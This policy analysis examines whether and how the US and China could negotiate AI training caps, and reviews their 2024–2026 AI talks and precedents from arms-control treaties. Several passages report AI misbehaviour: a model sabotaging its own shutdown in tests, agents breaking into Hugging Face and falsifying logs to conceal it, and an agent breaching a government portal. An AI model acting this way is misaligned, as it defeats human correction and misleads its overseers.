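The United States is ahead in AI. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, estimated shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing that China was eight months behind. He also writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that models double in capability every four months. If both figures are right, the best Chinese models have about a quarter of the capability of the best American ones, though McGuire doesn't say how he measures capability. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan said that Chinese models trailed by several months or more and that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power.

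Whether a cap preserves the American lead over China depends on its design. A freeze on new training would preserve the lead, because each side would keep the models it already had. A common ceiling above today's level would eventually close it. If American companies reached the ceiling in 12 months, Chinese companies would reach it in about 20, and the lead would be gone. So the leader will prefer a freeze and the follower a ceiling, and each may want concessions for accepting the other's choice.

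The longer an agreement lasts, the more it could affect the balance of power. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. Over that time, a country's shipyards and missile factories could matter more than an eight-month lead in AI.

Chinese officials and commentators have mostly read American proposals as attempts to preserve America's lead in AI. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, described the plan as choking off China first and negotiating a slowdown afterwards. Chinese experts interviewed for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium'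 is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) argued that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate aim to contain China.

Chinese state media show what Beijing wants people to hear rather than what its leaders privately believe. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes a China Daily editorial that objected to the terms of the American companies' plan, comparing it to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The same editorial supported talks on dangers that neither country could manage alone.

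Chinese leaders may also be less afraid of losing an AI race than Americans expect. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that human-level AI is less central to leading Chinese developers' thinking, and that China treats AI as a means to other goals, such as economic growth. A government that doesn't think the race will be decisive has less reason to make wider concessions in exchange for AI limits.

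#### Restraint by threat of sabotage

The follower could also try to hold the leader back by force. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, and fear of sabotage would deter states from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would combine deterrence with efforts to stay competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

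The follower's threat to attack could restrain the leader without a treaty or any concessions. Whether the follower would carry out the threat depends partly on how suddenly AI's benefits arrive. Pruet and colleagues reason that if the benefits arrive gradually, the follower can safely wait, and attacking would do it more harm than good. If a small lead can quickly become decisive, waiting may look worse than attacking.

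A threat of this kind ties AI closely to other military forces, since a state would need cyber weapons, or missiles that could reach a data centre, to carry it out. A government might also attack over an ordinary training run, because radar can detect a missile launch but nothing comparable shows that a rival's model is about to become decisive. The opinion article *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* warns that relying on such threats could escalate into open war and calls for a treaty instead.

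### What each side might ask for

Neither government has published a price for accepting an AI cap, but their existing disputes suggest what they would ask for.

China would probably first seek concessions on chips. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation turned to export controls at the first official AI talks in 2024. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that some countries were using "national security" as a cover for restricting others' access to advanced technology, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*.

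This would be a very large concession for the United States, because computing power is its largest advantage. McGuire expected China to produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In an article on American leadership in AI, Anthropic credits export controls with holding China back and says Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, loopholes and copying from American models. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a security argument for them.

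Selling chips is also hard to undo. If China broke the agreement, Washington could stop new sales the next day, but it couldn't get back the chips it had already sold. It could reduce the risk by selling only to data centres under monitoring, though China would then have to give inspectors access to those sites.

Nuclear concessions would be no easier. The United States might ask China to stop enlarging its arsenal, but China has refused to discuss limits until the two larger nuclear powers make deep cuts. The earlier arithmetic also shows why a small arsenal feels unsafe while AI is improving. China might ask for limits on American missile defences, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s, and President Trump would then have to curb Golden Dome, the national missile shield he announced in 2025.

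China could ask for an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, over which it suspended nuclear talks in 2024. Agreeing would weaken the island's defences, alarm Japan and other allies, and put the factories that make almost all advanced AI chips at greater risk. The United States could ask China to promise not to use force, but Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as an internal matter. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own leverage over the chip supply. They would make their own demands, such as security guarantees and access to technology.

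Trade concessions look easier to make than military ones, but any large enough to secure an AI cap would probably raise security concerns too. China could promise steady exports of rare earths, the metals it restricted in late 2025, but control over them is one of Beijing's best ways to counter American chip controls. The United States could lower tariffs or admit more Chinese technology companies, but many American officials suspect that Chinese software is used for spying.

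### Should the leader pay at all?

McGuire thinks Washington should make no wider concessions in return for AI limits. He would hold narrow talks on AI safety while tightening export controls and keeping them off the agenda. He expects this to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks Chinese leaders would then be frightened enough of American AI to welcome even modest limits on it, and would comply for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating. The talks would formally be separate, but their success would depend on the pressure created by export controls and the American lead.

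He rejects relaxing the controls because that would let China catch up and leave the United States hoping for Chinese goodwill. He also rejects waiting for a crisis. That might work, since Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement and the partial test ban within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but it would risk a disaster.

Pressure also has risks. It would strengthen the Chinese argument that safety talks are a cover for containment. And if a lead in AI can suddenly become decisive, China has a much stronger motive for sabotage when it is 24 months behind than when it is eight months behind.

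Dodge and Hochberg oppose any AI arms control with China. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies violated it. They compare such cheating to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also argue that even if nobody cheated, slowing everyone down would help whoever is behind.

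McGuire also expects poor compliance, but he disagrees with Dodge and Hochberg about what Beijing wants. He thinks Chinese strategists distrust arms control because they see it as a tool that great powers use to protect their advantages. Dodge and Hochberg think China strongly favours AI arms control because it would gain from it. The United States would have to offer China something to join if McGuire is right, but if Dodge and Hochberg are right, China would join willingly and the United States would be the one asking for concessions.

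Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people than negotiate. They admit that present controls leak and cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the West's hold over these inputs has a half-life of only five to ten years. If so, chip controls will give the West less leverage later, which is a reason to trade them soon. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably reply that trading them early is no use if China doesn't keep its side of the deal.

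### A bargain that lets China catch up

The most detailed proposal for a broad US–China deal is "Plan A", a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group, according to Semafor. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a scenario of which he wrote small parts. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that each could inspect. The scenario estimates that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Companies would keep training models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries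 raised together. Development would pause in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts, for work on making AI safe, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040.

Plan A mainly offers China concessions on AI itself. Companies would have to publish their training methods, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that letting other countries catch up is one of the plan's principles. Alexander argues that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The United States would give up its lead in return for a lower risk of losing control of AI, and neither side would have to settle the dispute over Taiwan or reduce its nuclear arsenal first.

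Enforcing the plan would still involve military force. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes a proposal to put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its own chips before its rival arrived. Friedman objects that such exposed sites might tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

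Friedman's main criticism concerns the distribution of power. Beijing would want access to American research and time to catch up, but Washington would refuse to give it either. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Better monitoring can't fix this, because it shows only whether the parties are keeping their promises. Plan A itself puts the chance that it, or something like it, will be adopted at only 5% to 20%.

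### Dangers that both sides share

The case against linking AI limits to wider military agreements is that some dangers, such as engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI, would hurt both the United States and China, whichever was ahead. Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that arms control has mainly dealt with threats that states pose to each other. If a limit protects both countries from a shared danger, each may want it without wider concessions in return.

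Kokotajlo adds that AI threatens its owner more than nuclear weapons do. An American warhead is very unlikely to strike the United States, but he thinks that under current conditions advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its developers. A lead in such a technology is worth less than it seems, so a country loses less by giving it up.

The compensation the leader would want for accepting a cap depends on how much the cap lowers its chance of losing control of its AI. Suppose the leader values the advantage it would give up at 10 points and would lose 100 if it lost control. A cap that lowered the chance by 5 percentage points would reduce its losses by 5 points on average, so it would still want at least 5 points of compensation. It would break even at 10 percentage points, and at 15 it should accept the cap without any compensation.

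Governments and experts can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when researchers hadn't told it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they had. They still conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible. China's official AI safety framework of September 2026 warns of models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But the framework is guidance for developers, and recognising these risks doesn't commit Beijing to giving up military power to reduce them.

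The shared-danger argument works best for limits that require armed forces to give up little. The United States and China have both renounced biological weapons by treaty, so safeguards that stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen deprive their armies of no legitimate capability. The same is largely true of keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches. McGuire calls this probably "a class of one", because he can think of no other military capability where both countries would willingly forgo AI. The Shenzhen understanding also covers other major operations, but it is still too vague to have required either government to give anything up.

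Governments will find it harder to accept limits on cyber capabilities without concessions in return, because their intelligence agencies want those capabilities. They could restrict public access to models with these capabilities and keep them for their own use, as the United States has partly done with Mythos. That protects both countries from criminals but does not reduce their rivalry.

The risk of losing control of AI poses the hardest problem, because reducing that risk may require limits on training itself, which would also hold back military AI. Both governments would accept such limits without wider concessions only if each thought the risk outweighed the military power it was giving up.

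## What have the US–China talks on AI shown?

The United States and China have talked about AI on and off since 2024, but as far as is publicly known, they have never negotiated a limit on training frontier AI. The talks produced a regular dialogue, a plan for a channel to report incidents, and two understandings about keeping humans in control of weapons. None of these formally depended on another agreement, though trade was often on the agenda at the same meetings.

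### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi authorised talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. The meeting ended without an agreement.

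MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute the outcome of the talks to who attended. The US sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. This explanation is plausible, but China chose its delegation, and it would have chosen much the same people if it mainly wanted to complain about chip controls.

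Another explanation, which Jake Sullivan gave the Los Angeles Times, is that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that human-level AI was coming, so warnings about losing control of it seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that China was so uninterested in human-level AI or so unaware of the risks.

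Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes this from a White House statement and reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Biden and Xi agreed on this even though China had suspended nuclear arms talks that July over arms sales to Taiwan.

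MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. The diplomats had to negotiate only when and where to announce that restraint. If this is right, the Lima statement is good evidence that Washington and Beijing can keep AI separate from a dispute over Taiwan, but it does little to show that they can agree on a limit that either would rather avoid.

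Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks. He said the administration didn't seem particularly interested, and the dialogue lapsed for about a year and a half. Separating AI from other issues could not have prevented this, because a change of government caused the interruption.

### Beijing, May 2026

The announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed some minds in Washington. But just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

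Trump and Xi agreed at their summit to hold talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, a vaguer description that committed Beijing only to talks. The two governments also set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment at the summit, but neither said that the AI dialogue depended on them.

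There was new friction over AI itself in the next few months. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In June the US government restricted foreign access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it later lifted the restriction on Fable 5. Nevertheless, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 24 July that Beijing was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

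### The dialogue and the incident channel, September 2026

The dialogue began on 20 September at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a team led by Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

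The AI dialogue was added to existing trade talks. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, then in their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). One advantage of this arrangement is that He could raise chips with the same Americans as a trade matter, whereas in Geneva the Chinese delegation had used a meeting on AI to complain about them. But if the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue would lose its meetings and its leading officials, even though no clause connects the two.

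Trump and Xi approved the results in Washington later that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, a further exchange by November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry used similar words but kept the term "AI" where the White House had switched to "super intelligence".

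At the same time, the leaders announced lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a two-month extension of their trade truce. CBS News reports that their governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. Trump called for arms control negotiations with China and Russia, according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). The reported wording does not make the AI channel conditional on any of this.

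Trump made clear that the channel would not lead to a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought the country was at least a year ahead and did not want to open up its AI to China. Kyle Chan, a China analyst, suggested in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that this confidence made it easier for Trump to approve the dialogue. But the same confidence gave him little reason to accept a cap, even if he was willing to discuss accidents.

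#### What the channel would need

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that neither government had made clear which incidents would count or what notice it would owe the other. Two recent incidents might count. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to conceal the break-in. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

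If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital network in Shanghai in the same way, the company would have to notice and tell Washington, where officials would have to judge the incident serious enough to report. Someone in Beijing would then have to take the call and believe that nobody had ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel.

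Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is much better suited to accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would have no reason to report it honestly and might even use the channel to pass it off as an accident. Honest reports carry a risk too, since explaining how an agent got into a network can reveal a weakness that others could exploit. Triolo expected the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protected such information.

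### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent was therefore leading the American side of the AI dialogue while his department was tightening the chip controls. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi received Trump as planned and discussed AI with him.

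This is the best evidence so far that the two governments can keep AI talks separate from export controls, but it has another possible explanation. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing needed Trump's goodwill to prevent more controls. If Xi continued the AI talks partly for that reason, they were connected to the chip dispute.

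Bessent announced the summit's main result on AI in a CNBC interview the next day. He said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second commitment covers far fewer decisions than the first, since most military decisions are minor. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) adds that, by Bessent's account, officials had a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons on the same trip. Bessent did not present either subject as a condition for the other.

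VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reproduces the Chinese account, in which Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The leaders did adopt a written declaration with Putin that day, which covers nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, according to Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace'*.

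The Shenzhen understanding is thus broader than the Lima statement but weaker in form. It also doesn't specify how much a human would have to do. For example, a commander might approve an operation in the morning, and software might then pick 200 targets during the day without anyone deciding on the individual strikes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the decisions reserved for humans are defined, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

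On 21 November Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November and that officials were preparing it within the trade consultations. Bessent had said earlier that month that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It is not clear whether they met on 27 November or what they agreed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia. If the truce lapses, that will test whether the AI dialogue can continue separately from the trade talks.

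| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Form | Connection to other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing | Meeting of officials | China raised export controls |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written statements by each government | None, although nuclear talks had stalled |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI | Public remarks by officials | None formally; trade and investment boards at the same summit |
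| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Written statements by each government | None formally; the dialogue meets within trade talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent's interview; vaguer Chinese account | None formally; new chip controls three days earlier |

The meetings since May 2026 suggest that Washington and Beijing can set up communication on AI without settling anything else. They show far less about whether the two governments can agree on limits in the same way. Both understandings on human control restrict how armed forces may use AI, but each government had its own reasons to accept those restrictions, and neither understanding includes a way to verify compliance. A stronger test would be a limit that required at least one side to give up something it wanted, and neither government is known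 to have proposed one.

### Dialogues that other crises ended

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the talks as a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, warned before the September summit that unrelated crises had ended many US–China dialogues. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. Talks also broke off after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

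The climate talks are probably the closest parallel to talks on AI. Climate change threatens both countries, and the talks had no formal link to Taiwan, yet Beijing stopped them to make a point about Taiwan. A separate dispute could also stop an AI dialogue, even if its founders had carefully kept the two apart.

So far, the AI dialogue has survived only milder trouble, such as the new chip controls. There has been no crisis over Taiwan and no deadly clash at sea since it began.

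A channel can also fail while it still formally exists. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call the Chinese defence minister on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China might be just as reluctant to answer after an AI incident that looked like an attack, when a conversation would be most useful.

The two militaries have been talking more since then. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and they met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Separate channels help if one closes, but they could also cause confusion. If an AI agent got into a naval network, it isn't obvious whether officials should use the military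 channel or the one the trade negotiators set up.

### Kimmel's survey

Former officials and AI safety specialists disagree about how much the talks could achieve. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six participants in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

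Former officials and participants in unofficial talks both thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

Four topics ranked highest on feasibility and value combined: the risk that AI could help someone build chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests largely coincide.

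A sample of seven former officials is far too small for precise rankings. If 50% corresponds to 3, the middle of the scale, a topic whose seven ratings add up to 20 has an average of 2.86, just below the middle. If one official had answered 4 instead of 2, the average would be 3.14 and the topic would count as feasible.

Kimmel also recruited the respondents through professional contacts and referrals, so they may not represent other negotiators or researchers, and none of the former officials had served on the Chinese side. The gap between the groups is unsurprising, since people who give their time to unofficial talks presumably expect talks to help, while the former officials had watched several fail. The respondents were judging whether a dialogue could make progress, which is much easier to achieve than a binding limit that both governments accept.

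Even so, the former officials considered nuclear risk one of the most feasible topics, and both of the governments' understandings on AI concern military decisions. AI talks can therefore cover military subjects while remaining separate from wider military agreements. The Lima statement, for example, dealt with nuclear weapons without addressing the size of any country's arsenal.

### Exchange information or negotiate limits?

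MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay technical and not become a negotiation. Experts from both governments would compare how they test and control models for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would not discuss export controls, China's open-source models or Chinese access to American models. Each country would adopt safety measures for its own reasons, without waiting for the other to do the same. The two governments would not aim for a treaty or even shared norms, though MacCarthy and Schonander accept that they might discuss red lines once they trust each other more.

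Other disputes can do little to disrupt this approach, because there is nothing to ratify or trade. It works well for measures that protect the country that adopts them. If China tests its models to make sure they won't help terrorists make a pathogen, it benefits whether or not the United States does the same. But a country that kept to a cap on training by itself would fall behind. Governments need an agreement for the measures they would not take alone, and MacCarthy and Schonander's dialogue would leave those out, at least at first.

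Some American critics consider even modest talks risky. Kimmel describes a camp that expects China to concede very little and to drag out negotiations to delay changes it dislikes. Both governments might also want a dialogue mainly to look responsible or to put off binding rules. A 2015 agreement gives the critics some support. The United States and China promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their companies. The promise depended on a government's intent, which neither trusted the other to judge, and it soon broke down.

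That experience is stronger evidence against vague promises than against talks. The Shenzhen understanding is vague in much the same way. Kimmel adds that China and the United States may mean different things by words such as "controllable", which Beijing sometimes uses to mean protection from foreign threats. A written text would at least reveal such differences.

Others want the dialogue to go further. Triolo, whose views MacCarthy and Schonander discuss, wants the governments to define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. McGuire would accept modest limits on American as well as Chinese AI, but told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

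Kimmel prefers to start with a working group on one or two topics, which would share information first and cooperate more closely if that went well. The incident channel would be a sensible first topic, but it requires more than MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange of best practices. If only Washington reported its companies' accidents, Beijing would learn about American weaknesses and give nothing in return. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it, and each would have to trust the other to comply.

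## How could an AI agreement be connected to other arms agreements without depending on them?

A channel for reporting incidents needs very little legal text, but a binding cap on AI training would need a treaty. The treaty's closing clauses on when it starts, how long it lasts and how a party may leave would largely determine how it is tied to agreements on other weapons. Governments have already tried several designs that fall between a treaty on one subject and a single settlement of every military dispute.

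### A framework first, protocols later

In a framework treaty, the parties agree on a general aim and leave most of the limits to later agreements, called protocols. Each protocol needs its own ratification, so a government can accept one and refuse the next. Finke gives the example of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed states to research. The binding limits on harmful chemicals came two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

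An AI framework might start with a protocol on reporting incidents, then add one on training compute and perhaps, years later, one on AI in missile defence. If the talks on missile defence collapsed, the earlier protocols would stay in force. Withdrawals would also do less damage than under a single broad treaty. Helfer (2012) notes in *Terminating Treaties* that under general treaty law a state must withdraw from the whole treaty, unless the text or the other parties allow otherwise. A government that left a broad treaty because of its missile chapter would therefore normally have to abandon the AI chapter too.

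The ozone negotiators had time to do research before imposing restrictions because the damage grew slowly. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that, and would apply restrictions from the start and have the parties decide later when to relax them.

Drafters can also provide for inventions that nobody can yet describe. In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) attached to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to discuss specific limits if anyone created missile defences based on "other physical principles". An AI treaty could include a similar promise about new training methods. But a promise to discuss limits leaves it unclear what is allowed until those limits are agreed. In 1985 the Reagan administration argued that the ABM Treaty allowed it to develop and test such new defences, and the Soviet Union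 disagreed.

### Separate treaties and promises of more

Negotiators could also hold AI and nuclear talks side by side, trade concessions between them, and sign separate treaties that don't mention each other. The Washington treaties of 1921–22 were roughly of this kind. Once in force, each treaty can remain in effect if the others fail, but the trade could still fail during ratification. If China accepted an AI cap in return for limits on American missile interceptors, the US Senate might approve the cap and reject the limits. China could protect itself only by delaying its own ratification until the Senate had voted on both.

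If the other talks aren't ready, the parties can sign one treaty and promise to keep negotiating. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both contain such promises, with very different results. The *Interim Agreement on Certain Measures* (1972), which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, contained a more careful version. Article VII committed both countries to continue "active negotiations" and added that the freeze would not prejudice the terms of any later limits. A government could therefore accept unequal numbers temporarily without conceding that they were fair.

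The agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missile launchers on submarines and the United States up to 710. The Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said the higher Soviet limit only partly made up for the submarines of America's NATO allies and for American submarine bases abroad, and he expected later talks to deal with the bases. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected the claim. Each government therefore signed with a different idea of what it was entitled to in the next negotiation. A Chinese government that accepted an AI cap in return for future talks on missile defence could face the same problem.

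### Tying one treaty's start to another

A stronger connection is a clause that stops one treaty from taking effect until another does. The closest precedent for AI concerns nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging canals. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), there was "no essential distinction" between the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive and that of a weapon. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Without a matching rule for peaceful explosions, either country could have tested a larger weapon by declaring the explosion peaceful.

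The 1976 treaty therefore set the same 150-kiloton limit for any single peaceful explosion. Under its protocol, every underground nuclear explosion outside the official weapons test sites counted as peaceful, so the two governments did not have to judge an explosion's purpose and neither could gain by relabelling one.

The peaceful-explosions treaty and the weapons-test treaty had to take effect together. Neither party could end the peaceful-explosions treaty while the weapons-test treaty remained in force, but either could leave it if the weapons-test treaty ended.

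Negotiators could copy this for AI by writing one treaty for declared military data centres and another for all other sites, with the same compute cap in both. Relabelling a training run would then achieve nothing either, and the military treaty could have its own inspection rules. But both treaties would have to wait for the slower negotiation to finish. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, an American document from the time, explains that Washington did not seek ratification of the 1974 treaty until the companion treaty was ready, because the first would have been incomplete without it. The two nuclear treaties did not take effect until December 1990, mainly because the United States wanted better verification.

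Other tied treaties have had mixed results. The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement took effect together just over four months after they were signed. In November 1992 Russia's parliament approved START, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, on condition that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine first joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine was the last to join, on 5 December 1994, and START took effect that day. The condition worked partly because Washington and Moscow wanted the same thing, and because the negotiators dealt with Ukraine's demands for compensation and security guarantees.

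START II never took effect, because the US Senate never approved the missile defence agreements that Russia had made a condition. The Arms Control Association notes that the Russian parliament had already postponed its vote on the treaty twice after American air strikes, on Iraq in December 1998 and on Yugoslavia in March 1999.

While a treaty awaits ratification, governments can reduce the harm from the delay by promising to act as if it were already in force. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in May 1972, though either could end the arrangement by announcing that it no longer intended to ratify. In the meantime, they could watch each other's missile silos by satellite. An AI cap would be harder to monitor during this period, because inspectors would normally have no right of access until the treaty took effect.

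### How long the agreement lasts

Treaties also become linked to other disputes when they come up for renewal. In a July 2026 study, Finke asks when an international cap on training compute should end. He surveys START, the ABM Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone agreements. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover what happens if one state wants to leave before the parties have achieved their goal.

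Finke compares several ways to decide when to relax a cap. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be better evidence, though someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate guide, but experts don't agree on how much would be enough.

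Finke therefore recommends an initial five-year period, during which a new international organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

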